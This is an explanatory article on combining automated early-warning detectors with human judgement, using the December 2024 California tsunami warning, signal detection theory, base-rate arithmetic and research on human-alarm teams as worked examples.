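# Combining automated early warning with human judgement in crises

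## How a warning travels from sensor to decision

An early-warning system combines sensors, software, people and procedures to turn signs of coming harm into a warning while there is still time to act. Governments and international bodies run such systems for missile attack, earthquakes, floods, epidemics, famine and war. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), in its glossary entry for *early warning system*, lists four linked parts: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, communication of the warning by an official source, and preparedness to respond. It adds a feedback mechanism for improving the system, and notes that failure in any one part can cause the whole system to fail.

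Software now does much of the detecting, but people usually still make the decisions. In SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a report for the European Commission, European science academies found that AI does well at standardised, data-heavy tasks of the kind that recur in floods, wildfires and droughts. It does poorly when the situation is new, when training data are lacking, and when someone has to make a moral trade-off. These conditions are common in a crisis, which the academies define as a severe threat to a society's basic values or functioning that demands a response under deep uncertainty.

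### One alarm from start to finish

At 10:44 a.m. on 5 December 2024, a strong earthquake struck off the coast of northern California. Seismometers recorded the shaking, but shaking is only a proxy for a tsunami, and gauges that measure the sea cannot detect a wave until it reaches them. Sensors in other fields also measure harm only indirectly. SAPEA points out that a satellite image can show how far a flood extends but not how many people inside it lack safe drinking water.

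The next stage is classification, in which software and analysts work out what kind of event the sensors have picked up. In *Anatomy of a tsunami warning*, the science writer Rebecca Owen (2025) explains that location and magnitude come quickly, but the type of fault may stay unknown for up to twenty minutes after the shaking ends. The fault type greatly affects the risk of a tsunami. A thrust fault pushes up the seabed and the water above it. On a strike-slip fault, the two sides slide past each other, which seldom causes a tsunami, although a strike-slip earthquake at Palu in Indonesia caused a devastating one in 2018. The Californian earthquake turned out to be strike-slip.

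The US National Tsunami Warning Center could not wait to find out, because it must issue an alert within five minutes. Dave Snider, its warning coordinator, told Owen that the first messages are therefore "largely procedural". The center's *Public Tsunami Message Number 1* (2024) went out at 10:49. It gave a preliminary magnitude of 7.3, a stretch of coast from near Santa Cruz to southern Oregon, and forecast arrival times of 11:10 at Fort Bragg, 11:20 at Crescent City and 12:10 at San Francisco. It contained no observations of actual waves. At this point, the display stage, these few lines were most of the evidence that officials down the coast had.

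Human checking and collective assessment took place while the warning was already in force. Snider says fuller analysis takes 30 to 60 minutes. The center revised the magnitude and kept the warning at 11:24, in *Public Tsunami Message Number 2* (2024).

Meanwhile, some cities and counties ordered evacuations and others only passed the warning on by text message and social media, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about Northern California's rare tsunami warning* (2024). Some residents headed for higher ground, and others drove to the beach for a better view, although the center's message had told people not to. *Cape Mendocino, California Tsunami, December 5, 2024*, an event page from NOAA, the center's parent agency, records that schools in Pacifica and Arcata evacuated and that the Bay Area's rapid-transit trains stopped.

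The center cancelled the warning at 11:54 in *Public Tsunami Message Number 3* (2024), having recorded no destructive tsunami. The Associated Press reported that the cancellation came before the wave was due, which was true of San Francisco, but the forecast arrival times at Fort Bragg and Crescent City had passed more than half an hour earlier.

The last stage is correcting the system itself. Owen found that the alerts followed weather-forecast zones, so they also reached phones far inland, and that residents could not easily check on the official website whether the alert covered them. The National Weather Service planned a new site for autumn 2025, though Owen noted that budget cuts might delay it.

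Coupling here means that a machine's output changes human judgement, and human judgement changes what the machine does or looks for. *Toward a typology of weak-signal early alert systems* argues that early-warning systems should be designed for both, with human verification of faint signals and tuning of the response as integral parts. In many systems, the feedback from people to the machine is the weaker of the two. An operator who rejects an alarm but cannot record why corrects one decision without changing the detector.

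### The vocabulary of detection

Engineers and psychologists describe the errors of such a chain in the language of signal detection theory. The signal is the event the system is looking for, or the evidence that event gives off. Noise is everything else that can look like it. A detector that must answer yes or no can then produce four results, which teaching material from Hanover College lays out in a grid much like this one:

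| | Threat is real | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning** | Miss | Correct rejection |

A warning's place in the grid depends on how the event is defined. The warning of 5 December was a false alarm if only a destructive tsunami counts, but a hit if a tsunami of any size does, since the earthquake generated a tsunami, according to NOAA. Error rates for two systems are comparable only if both are scored using the same definition.

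Signal detection theory places evidence on a single scale, with one bell-shaped curve for the readings that noise produces and another, overlapping but further along, for the readings that a signal produces. The threshold, or criterion, is the point on the scale above which a reading counts as a signal. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The University of Birmingham's *Signal Detection Theory* notes explain that the method is meant to separate threshold from sensitivity, because a cautious observer and a poor one can make the same number of errors for different reasons.

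A detector with a d′ of 2, curves of equal width and a threshold midway between the peaks catches about 84 per cent of real threats and raises a false alarm in about 16 per cent of harmless cases. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation cuts false alarms to about 2 per cent, but the detector then catches only half the threats. Whoever raises the threshold accepts more missed threats in return for fewer false alarms, without making the detector any better at telling threats from harmless cases. Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection* tutorial compares this choice to a statistician's choice of significance level. The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does and on the base rate, and signal detection theory has a formula for calculating it.

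The base rate is how often the threatening event occurs among all the cases the system examines. It helps determine the predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are true. People often confuse predictive value with the hit rate, the share of real events that the system detects. Suppose a river alarm sounds fifty times in ten years and five of those alarms come before a flood, so its predictive value is 10 per cent. If those were the only floods in that period, its hit rate is 100 per cent. Both figures are accurate. Residents who left home for the forty-five false alarms will have noticed the low predictive value, though the engineer who built the system will tend to quote the hit rate.

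### Four kinds of work to automate

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four kinds of function that a system can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying that decision out. Each can be automated to a different degree, so describing how automated a warning system is requires a level for each function rather than a single level for the whole system.

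The tsunami warning was automated unevenly. Instruments gathered the seismic data automatically. Analysis began with a rapid preliminary estimate and drew on more scientific work as the hour went on. The first decision, to issue a warning, largely followed a fixed rule, while later decisions to keep or cancel it depended on an assessment of the evidence. The warning reached phones electronically, but moving people off the shore was almost entirely manual.

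The US Army's Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system, an example in DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), has a very different profile. It detects and tracks incoming rounds and fires at them automatically. A person only certifies the target, usually in a very short window, which is a single step in the third function. By contrast, Følstad, Engen and colleagues (2017), in *Automation in Human-Machine Networks*, studied software for public crisis management in which people made nearly all the decisions and the system automatically did only what its users had set it up to do. Those users wanted more automation and asked for software that would fetch the relevant contingency plans by itself, provided they could stop it. The study rests on interviews with twelve people about one product, so it shows what some practitioners want but provides little evidence about what would work.

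A meta-analysis by Onnasch and others (2014), cited by Følstad and colleagues, found that automation limited to acquiring and analysing information typically improves routine performance without making matters worse when the automation fails. This is some evidence for automating those early functions first. Doing so still affects the decisions people make, because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", as Parasuraman and colleagues wrote. For example, when software ranks a thousand reports and shows an analyst the top twenty, the analyst still makes the decision, but the software has already determined most of what that decision will be about.

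In an exchange with David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning accept that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often don't match what observers find in real control rooms. It is safer to use the four functions as a checklist for describing a system than as a theory of how well its operators will perform.

### How much time a warning leaves

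What a person can contribute depends heavily on the time available for judgement. That is the time before the harm arrives, minus the time needed to detect the threat and carry out the protective action.

In California, how long the center could safely wait before issuing a warning varied by town. The center forecast that the first waves would reach Fort Bragg 26 minutes after the earthquake. If it had waited the full twenty minutes to learn the type of fault, Fort Bragg would have had about six minutes to clear its shore, and San Francisco more than an hour. Both places received the same message, even though only San Francisco had time for the extra check.

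Warnings fall roughly into three classes by the time they leave.

Missile attacks and earthquakes allow the shortest warning, from seconds to minutes. There is no time to gather new kinds of evidence, so a person can only compare the alarm with other sensors already connected, apply a rule written beforehand, or disbelieve the alarm, as a Soviet duty officer did in 1983 when a satellite alarm indicated American missiles. In the last seconds before an earthquake's shaking arrives, a person cannot realistically do even that, so human judgement has to be applied earlier, when the alarm threshold is designed.

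Floods and outbreaks commonly leave hours or days to check a warning. A forecaster can wait for the next gauge reading or telephone someone who can see the river, and an epidemiologist can ask a hospital whether a cluster of reports is real. These checks can add information that the software never had, which is more useful than a second opinion on the same data.

Signs of a war or famine can, in principle, appear months ahead. Analysts then have time to commission new reporting, debate rival explanations and test a model's assumptions. But the signs also stay ambiguous for longer, and officials can always put off the decision until more evidence comes in. SAPEA similarly distinguishes preparedness work, which may allow time for data collection and deliberation, from operational response, which requires rapid processing.

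The classes describe how much time is left, which depends on more than the type of hazard. A tsunami from an earthquake near Japan would take hours to reach San Francisco. One from a fault just off San Francisco would leave so little time that it would belong in the same class as missiles.

### What "a human decides" leaves open

Officials usually describe the human role in such a system by where people stand relative to a "loop", the cycle from detection to action. The standard definitions come from the debate over robotic weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and fires only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop acts by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. A weapon with humans out of the loop acts without any human input or interaction.

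The terms apply to warning if "action" means issuing the alert or starting the response. A duty officer who must approve each alert is in the loop. One who watches alerts go out and can cancel them is on the loop. When an earthquake alarm stops trains automatically, people are out of the loop. A scale by Endsley and Kiris (1995), which MITRE summarises in a paper on aviation automation, has similar levels. At one level the system decides and acts once the human agrees, at the next the human "can only veto", and at the top the human does nothing.

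Time pressure pushes systems along this scale. In 2020, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy was head of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. He told a Senate committee that year that the military had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop so that it could decide "at the speed of relevance".

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks terms like "in the loop" and "on the loop" should be abandoned. One of his objections is that which term applies depends on how the process is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead. His more damaging objection is that "in the loop" sets no minimum for what the person knows or does. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is as much in the loop as someone who understands the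 inputs and can shape the result. Human Rights Watch had already conceded part of this in 2012, when it counted weapons under very limited human supervision as effectively "out of the loop".

DiNapoli writes about targeting, where the machine's output may be lethal, but he extends the argument to missile defence, and it holds for warning generally. The phrase "in the loop" also carries legal weight. A 2024 White House framework barred US agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing or executing a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. That covers missile warning, which informs the president, but an officer who sees only the software's conclusion and passes it on would arguably satisfy the wording.

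It is more useful to ask whether the person can see the underlying readings or only a conclusion, whether they have a source that does not depend on the same sensors, whether they have time to consult it, and whether they are allowed to say no. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology whom DiNapoli cites, sets a similar standard. He considers a lethal decision legitimate only if it involves a trained, well-informed and accountable human with enough time to deliberate.

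A system's design can lead people into error even when they have formal control. When the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors, the crew were steering the ship themselves, but control had shifted to another station on the bridge without their realising it. The Navy blamed the crew, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made their errors more likely.

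At 10:50 on 5 December 2024, a county emergency manager in California was in the loop by any definition, with real authority to evacuate or wait. But the manager had only a magnitude, a map reference and a list of arrival times, and had nobody to ask whether the seabed had moved up or sideways.

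## Why automated warnings of rare events are often wrong

The manager's confidence in the warning should have depended partly on how accurate the center's instruments were and partly on how often such earthquakes produce a destructive tsunami. Even a detector that is rarely wrong will produce mostly false alarms if the event is rare enough.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose 1 in every 1,000 cases is a real event, and a detector catches 95 per cent of real events but raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless cases. Among 100,000 cases, it catches 95 of the 100 real events and raises false alarms in 999 of the 99,900 harmless cases. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, about 8.7 per cent, are correct.

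Bayes' theorem gives the answer for any base rate. With P for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

predictive value = (P × H) / [P × H + (1 − P) × F]

When the probability of an event is 0.001, the false-alarm rate counts for almost a thousand times as much as the hit rate. Raising the hit rate to 100 per cent lifts the predictive value, the share of warnings that are correct, to only 9.1 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent lifts it to about 49 per cent.

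If half the cases in a laboratory test were real events, 99 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be true. In *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, Cazares (2017) blames the gap between laboratory and operational results for many disputes between developers and users of military and security detectors. As with the river alarm, developers quote figures that don't depend on the base rate, whereas operators notice the predictive value. In her hypothetical example, an air-cargo scanner catches 90 per cent of threats with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, yet only 15 per cent of its alarms are true, because only about one item in a hundred contains a threat. Cazares accepts testing on a half-and-half sample, which is cheaper, as long as the testers then recalculate the predictive value with a realistic base rate.

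People who build detectors can also be surprised by the number of false alarms. In *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), researchers trained software to spot malicious computer commands and then ran it on live data from many clients. It produced far more false alarms than they expected, which they traced to the low base rate of malicious commands. They advised against letting such a detector raise alerts without further filtering.

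The first stage of missile warning has an even lower predictive value. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, reports about 1,200 false alarms for each real missile launch in data from the Space-Based Infrared System, the US satellites that detect the heat of rockets. These are false tracks in the satellite data, not warnings to a president, but people or software still have to discard them.

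A satellite collects a continuous stream of data, with no obvious unit to count as a case. Cazares points out that nobody can count all the places on a road where a roadside-bomb detector rightly gave no alarm. Engineers therefore count false alarms per hour or per kilometre. Even a tiny error rate adds up when a system makes many checks. A system that checks its readings once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year, so a one-in-a-million chance of error at each check produces a false alarm about every two years. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) similarly argues that when a population of millions is screened, extremely rare coincidences are bound to happen to somebody.

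### What a second sensor adds

One remedy is to require two sensors to agree. Before any alarm, the odds of a real event in the example are 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies them by H/F, or 95, to give 95 to 999. If a second sensor of the same quality has independent errors, its alarm multiplies the odds by 95 again, to about 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90 per cent.

Two sensors are independent here if, once we know whether the event is real, an error by one does not change the probability that the other will err. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) explicitly assume this in their model of alarms in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, but the assumption often fails in real systems.

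Suppose the second sensor repeats 20 per cent of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because the same weather affects both. An alarm from the second sensor then multiplies the odds of a real event by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, instead of 95. The predictive value drops to about 31 per cent.

| Rule, applied to 100,000 cases | Real events caught, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
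| One sensor | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Two independent sensors must agree | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Two must agree, but the second repeats 20% of the first's false alarms | 90 | 200 | 31% |

Two sensors can each have a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and still give false alarms at the same time, because one fault or condition can make several supposedly separate checks fail together. This is called common-cause failure. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal it, so someone has to check whether their false alarms coincide.

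Requiring both sensors to agree also doubles the missed events in the example, from 5 to 10. Designers can recover some of these events by lowering each sensor's threshold, as long as the sensors' errors are independent. If the alarm instead sounds when either sensor triggers, the pair misses almost no events but produces nearly 2,000 false alarms.

Cazares uses a second scanner to re-examine only the 590 items that the first one flagged. It raises 108 alarms, of which 88 are true, so the predictive value rises from 15 to 81 per cent. The ten threats that the first scanner missed never reach the second. The improvement depends on the second scanner clearing 480 of the 500 harmless items that the first had flagged. If it flagged a fifth of them again, the predictive value would be only 47 per cent.

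Earthquake monitoring provides a real test of agreement between detectors. Monitoring software groups the arrival times of seismic waves at many stations into earthquakes, and sometimes builds an earthquake out of unrelated noise. In *QuakeConsensus*, Liao and Lee (2026) ran five such programs on records from Taiwan and kept only the events that at least two programs found. On 28,129 isolated earthquakes with noise added, one program built 653 events from the noise, while the combined list contained only 20 such events. But the programs often mislocated real earthquakes in similar ways, and these location errors made up most of the errors left in the combined list. Overall, the study counted 4.2 per cent of the combined list's events as false, compared with 5.3 to 10.2 per cent for the single programs.

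A harder test used 11,917 overlapping aftershocks. False events made up 11.5 per cent of the combined list, hardly better than the 11.8 per cent for the single program with the lowest share, although the combined list included 84 per cent of the earthquakes and that program found only 64 per cent. Liao and Lee, who developed the voting method and one of the five programs, acknowledge that voting "cannot remove errors that two associators share". All five programs also worked from the output of the same upstream software, so any mistake in it was passed to all of them.

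Missile-warning organisations try to get independent evidence by requiring two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, a practice known as dual phenomenology. Typically, a satellite detects the heat of a rocket and a ground radar detects the rocket itself, so sunlight that confuses the satellite should not affect the radar. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* argues that China's interest in merging data from different sensors, together with optimism about AI's ability to recognise false alarms, works against this practice. The worry makes sense because if a single program merges both streams and reports one conclusion, a fault in that program can corrupt the evidence from both sensors.

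### Where to put the threshold

The formula for the best threshold is:

β* = [(1 − P) / P] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here β is a likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable a reading is if the event is real than if it is noise. The detector should sound the alarm when β exceeds β*. Meyer and Kuchar count only the harm each error adds compared with the correct response, which is silence when there is no threat and a warning when there is one. Missing an event therefore adds almost no harm if a warning would have come too late for anyone to act on it, however terrible the event is.

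A rare event argues for a high threshold, because (1 − P)/P is large: 999 in the example. A catastrophic miss argues for a low one, because it makes the cost ratio small. The example detector has a sensitivity, d′, of about 4 if its noise and signal curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Moving only its threshold gives these results:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β* | Real events caught, of 100 | False alarms in 100,000 cases | Alarms that are true |
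|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| 260 | 3.8 | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 98 | 2,350 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 8,000 | 1.2% |

So the original setting was right only for someone who thinks a miss is about 260 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thinks it is 10,000 times as bad should accept about 7,000 more false alarms to catch the last four or five events. A very low predictive value can therefore result from a sensible choice of setting rather than a bad detector.

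Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* argues that fire alarms are worthwhile even though most are false, because the inconvenience is small compared with the lives they save. It is much more critical of programmes that search phone and location records for terrorists. The security expert Bruce Schneier roughly estimated that these would produce tens of millions of false alarms for every real plot, and each false alarm takes investigators' time and may intrude on an innocent person.

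The harm from a false alarm also depends on how people respond. If a missile alarm leads a crew to check another sensor, a false one takes up a few minutes of their time. If it leads to a nuclear launch, a false alarm could do about as much harm as the attack itself. The ratio of harm from a false alarm to harm from a missed attack then rises towards 1, so it no longer justifies lowering the high threshold needed for rare events. One detector therefore needs several thresholds, with a low one for asking someone to look and an extremely high one for an irreversible action.

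The formula is hard to use for such events because nobody has a measured base rate for nuclear attack. If the estimate of P is ten times too high, β* will be about ten times too low.

### Where the errors come from

The false-alarm and miss rates in these calculations combine errors with very different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Unusual natural conditions can produce sensor readings that look like a threat. Sunbeams passing through cloud set off the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). The problem is common wherever sensors record only indirect signs. Faillettaz (2026), in *A Unified Conceptual Framework for Gravitational Instabilities*, explains that a slope may start moving faster because it is close to collapse or because of a temporary disturbance, and the measurements can look alike. Snow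 or dense vegetation can also hide a threat by stopping satellite radar from measuring whether a slope is moving.

Hardware faults can trigger false alarms, as a failed computer chip did in the American missile warning system in 1980, but they can also stop a sensor from recording, which is easy to mistake for safety. This matters in monitoring for secret nuclear tests, where analysts reason that if a nearby station recorded nothing, a supposed explosion probably did not happen. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses this reasoning and therefore has to distinguish stations that recorded no wave from stations that were out of service. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) notes that researchers have developed learned earthquake detectors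 mainly on fairly complete networks and paid comparatively little attention to missing channels or raised noise.

Test data can cause a false alarm even when the detector works perfectly. In 1979, an exercise scenario appeared on live American warning displays as an apparent Soviet attack. Provenance, a record of where data came from, helps prevent this kind of error if it stays attached to the data all the way to the display. A more sensitive detector would not have helped, because the exercise data were meant to look like an attack.

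Data that were accurate when recorded can mislead once they are out of date. If a river gauge stops transmitting but its last reading stays on the screen, a forecaster may see a safe level while the water is rising, or a flood level after the flood has passed. The screen does not show that the reading is old unless it also displays the reading's age.

Drift is a growing difference between the conditions engineers tuned a detector for and the conditions in which people use it. *Evaluating PhaseNet on Teleseismic Data with MsPASS* (2026) names waveforms unlike the training examples as a key challenge for deep-learning programs that pick out seismic waves. Conditions can also change while the instruments and software stay the same. Faillettaz points out that rain that has no effect on an intact slope can bring down a damaged one, so a warning rule with a fixed rainfall threshold will produce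 both false alarms and misses.

The training examples may also have been unrepresentative from the start. Detectors that learn only from systems already prone to sudden change produce too many false alarms when researchers apply them to other systems. *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022) describes this problem, including in its own method.

Deliberate deception differs from all of these because an opponent looks for the detector's weak points. An attacker might feed false data into a warning system. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, lists this risk alongside sensor, transmission and computer errors. An attacker might also hide a real event where the detector is least likely to flag it. Cohen and colleagues left an event's location out of their final screening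 rule, even though it might have improved the predictions, because a state planning a secret test could have chosen a place where the rule was less likely to flag events. Deception also makes the arithmetic less reliable, because a hit rate measured on earthquakes may be far too high for events that an opponent is trying to hide.

Finally, there may be too few real events to learn from. *Rare Failure Prediction via Event Matching for Aerospace Applications* (2019) describes an attempt to predict engine shutdowns from the records of 32 aircraft. Shutdowns happened on only 5 of 34,777 flights, too few for the researchers' automatic method of choosing alarms. The researchers also allowed more false alarms because the failure was so serious.

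Five events are also too few to test a detector. Even if it caught all five, its true hit rate could be as low as 55 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show with the same confidence that it detects at least 95 per cent of events, it would have to catch 59 out of 59.

### Events that have never happened

Engineers can measure the false-alarm rate even if the event has never happened. Every alarm so far has been false, so they divide the number of alarms by the time the system has been running. They can also run a detector on recordings that contain only background noise. *GW-FALCON* (2026) does this for software meant to give early warning of collisions involving neutron stars. The paper reports a false-alarm rate for typical high-confidence alerts of no more than roughly one every ten to a hundred days.

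Engineers cannot measure the hit rate, because there have been no real events to detect. Simulations partly make up for this, but they test whether the detector recognises what its designers imagined. If the designers are wrong about what an attack will look like, the detector and the simulation will probably both contain the same mistake.

Engineers can validate some parts of a warning system. Countries often launch rockets for tests and spaceflight, so engineers have many chances to check whether a missile-warning system detects a launch. Detecting a large surprise attack is a different task, because it may involve decoys, jamming and hundreds of launches at once. A high hit rate for single launches is useful evidence, but no test has shown that the rate would be as high in an attack.

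Even a good false-alarm record is limited evidence that a detector is reliable. A detector with no false alarms in ten years could still, at 95 per cent confidence, have a true rate of nearly one every three years. Those years may also have been calm, with few of the unusual exercises and troop movements that a crisis brings. And a detector can't be judged by its false alarms alone, since one that is switched off never raises any.

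### What machine learning can reduce

Some writers on nuclear policy hope that AI will ease these problems. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the argument that AI could make early warning more accurate, reducing both false alarms and misses, because it can process large amounts of data quickly. A report on emerging technology by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, also lists "improved warning confidence" among the opportunities (NTI, 2025). But *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warns that relying more heavily on AI may bring its own risks of false positives and false negatives. Better evidence comes from seismology, where researchers have many real events and can count the errors.

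Cohen and colleagues used 587,407 events that an automatic system had reported to the international organisation monitoring the nuclear test-ban treaty. Human analysts later rejected more than 58 per cent of them. The researchers trained several programs to predict those rejections and set each to keep 95 per cent of the valid events. A simple version, using little more than an event's depth, its magnitude and the number of stations involved, rejected 30 per cent of the false ones. Adding a comparison between the recorded waves and those expected from physics raised this to only 35 per cent. When the program also considered which stations should have detected the event and which did, it rejected 59 per cent. The best program combined all this with the raw pattern of detections and rejected 72 per cent.

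On the original mix of events, the best program would raise the share of valid events from about 42 to 70 per cent. That is a large improvement, and much of it came from giving the software a piece of reasoning that analysts already used. The program would also discard one valid event in twenty. "Valid" here means a real seismic event of any kind, usually one unrelated to weapons, so the result does not show how many secret nuclear tests the program would catch.

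There is less evidence from missile warning. Reim reports that machine learning developed by Northrop Grumman cuts false tracks from the infrared satellites by 80 per cent. C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, reported that the company aimed to deliver it in early 2025. If the claim is correct, about 240 false alarms would remain for each real launch instead of 1,200. That would save crews much work, though more than 99 per cent of the alarms would still be false. The 80 per cent figure also comes from the manufacturer, and the benefit of the reduction depends on how many real launches the software also discards.

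Machine learning can help to separate real events from familiar kinds of noise, particularly when there are thousands of labelled examples of both. This can increase d′, but it does not change the base rate. In the original example, cutting false alarms by 80 per cent would raise the share of alarms that are true from 8.7 to about 32 per cent. If the event occurred in one case in a million, only about one alarm in 2,000 would be true, even with that cut.

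Machine learning also does little to prevent errors caused by a convincing exercise recording or an hour-old sensor reading, unless engineers tell the program where its data came from and how old they are. It may make drift harder to notice, because a trained program can report high confidence even in cases unlike any in its training data. More computing power does not provide real examples of an attack that has never happened. SIPRI (2024) lists a lack of good-quality data, unreliable output and vulnerability to cyberattack among the obstacles to using AI in nuclear systems.

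Expert reviewers labelled the data in the test-ban study, so a program trained on those labels may also learn the reviewers' mistakes. If the same experts then check the program's output, they will tend to approve those mistakes, so their agreement will be weaker evidence that the output is correct than it seems.

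## How much a person and an alarm can achieve together

A person who checks an alarm acts as a second detector, with their own threshold and sensitivity (d′). Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed automated factories, airliner flight decks and power-plant control rooms this way. They treated the operator and the alarm as two noisy channels with partly correlated errors and worked out how well the two could detect a fault together. Meyer and Kuchar used a similar model to calculate the most a person can gain from an alarm that only signals yes or no.

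To compare the person, the alarm and the pair, they calculate d′ from hits and false alarms:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent. The earlier detector with a hit rate of 84 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent therefore has a d′ of about 2. The formula also works for a pair if the pair's final decisions count as those of a single detector.

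### Two thresholds for one person

In this model, the alarm gives its output first, and the person then looks at their own evidence and decides. The person needs two thresholds for that evidence. A threat is more probable when the alarm sounds, so they should accept weaker evidence than they would without it. When the alarm is silent, they should demand stronger evidence.

To find them, the person should multiply β*, the best threshold for a single detector, by a factor that depends on the alarm's hit rate, H, and false-alarm rate, F:

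after an alarm: F / H

after silence: (1 − F) / (1 − H)

Meyer and Kuchar give an example in which half the cases are real threats, a false alarm is half as bad as a miss, and the person and the alarm each have a d′ of 1. They measure evidence on a scale with harmless cases centred on −0.5 and real threats centred on 0.5. Without an alarm, β* is 0.5. The person's cutoff should be the natural logarithm of β* divided by their d′, which is −0.693, and they should call anything above it a threat. The alarm has a cutoff of −0.3, so it catches about 79 per cent of threats and sounds in 42 per cent of harmless cases. The person's cutoff should fall to −1.321 when the alarm sounds and rise to 0.313 when it stays silent.

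Given 100 real threats and 100 harmless cases, the person alone would catch 88 threats and raise 58 false alarms. With the alarm and the two cutoffs, the person would still catch 88 threats but raise 45 false alarms.

When the alarm is good and the event is rare, the two thresholds lie much further apart. In the earlier example, with a 95 per cent hit rate, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and one real event in 1,000 cases, β* was 999 if both errors were equally serious. A person using that detector should lower β* to about 10.5 after an alarm and raise it to nearly 20,000 when there is no alarm.

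The ratio between those last two figures depends only on the alarm's hit and false-alarm rates, not on the person's skill or how harmful errors are. An operator therefore needs to know both rates, but nobody can measure the hit rate for an event that has never happened.

### The most that a pair can gain

If the person could see the alarm's full reading, rather than just whether it had crossed a threshold, the highest sensitivity the pair could reach would be:

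d′ = √(dH′² + dA′²)

Here dH′ is the person's sensitivity and dA′ is the alarm's. A yes/no alarm discards some of this information. To find the best result with such an alarm, Meyer and Kuchar tried different alarm thresholds and adjusted the person's two thresholds to each one. This formula comes close to their results:

d′ ≈ √(dH′² + dA′² − 0.3 dH′dA′)

The table shows their computed results for three pairs. The last two columns convert d′ into the share of correct decisions, assuming that threats and harmless cases are equally common and both kinds of error are equally serious.

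| Person's d′ | Alarm's d′ | Limit with full reading | Best with yes/no alarm | Correct, better partner alone | Correct, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | about 1.3 | 69% | 74% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 69% | 71% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.24 | 2.06 | 84% | 85% |

For the unequal pairs, the approximate formula gives 1.05 and 2.10, slightly different from the computed values. It should not be used when one partner's d′ is less than 0.3 times the other's, because it predicts that the pair will do worse than its better member, which could not happen if the person used the alarm correctly.

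Partners of similar skill gain most because each can often correct the other. A much weaker partner seldom has strong enough evidence to do so. Suppose an alarm with a d′ of 2 and a threshold midway between the two curves goes off. It multiplies the odds of a threat by about 5.3, so a person with a d′ of 1 should overrule it only if their own evidence favours "no threat" by more than 5.3 to 1. They will have evidence that strong in about 12 per cent of the alarm's false alarms, but also in about 1.5 per cent of its true alarms, which they will wrongly dismiss. Overall, the person reduces the error rate only from about 16 to 15 per cent. There may be good reasons to keep a person in charge of a far more sensitive detector, but the model gives little reason to expect them to make it more accurate in routine cases.

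These maxima also depend on setting the alarm's threshold to suit the pair. According to Sorkin and Woods, designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm the best detection and false-alarm rates on its own, which is not the best setting for the pair. They argue that large gains are possible if designers take the operator's workload into account. For example, an operator with time to examine every alert can probably use a lower threshold than one who is busy with other work.

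### When the pair does worse than its better member

The results so far assume that the person moves their thresholds exactly as far as the alarm's quality warrants. Meyer and Kuchar also calculated how the pair performs when the person moves them too little or too far. If the person keeps the same threshold whatever the alarm does, they are ignoring it, and the pair performs like the person alone. Moving the thresholds much too far amounts to obeying the alarm, so the pair then performs like the alarm alone.

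If the person and the alarm are equally good, the pair does at least as well as either alone, even if the person trusts the alarm too much or too little. If they are unequal, the pair can easily do worse than the better one alone. Trusting the alarm too much does harm when it is half as sensitive as the person, though ignoring it then makes very little difference. If the alarm is three times as sensitive, the harm comes from trusting it too little. Even partial distrust can make the pair worse than the alarm alone. A person with a d′ of 1 who moves their thresholds only half as far as they should for an alarm with a d′ of 2 will be right about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the alarm alone.

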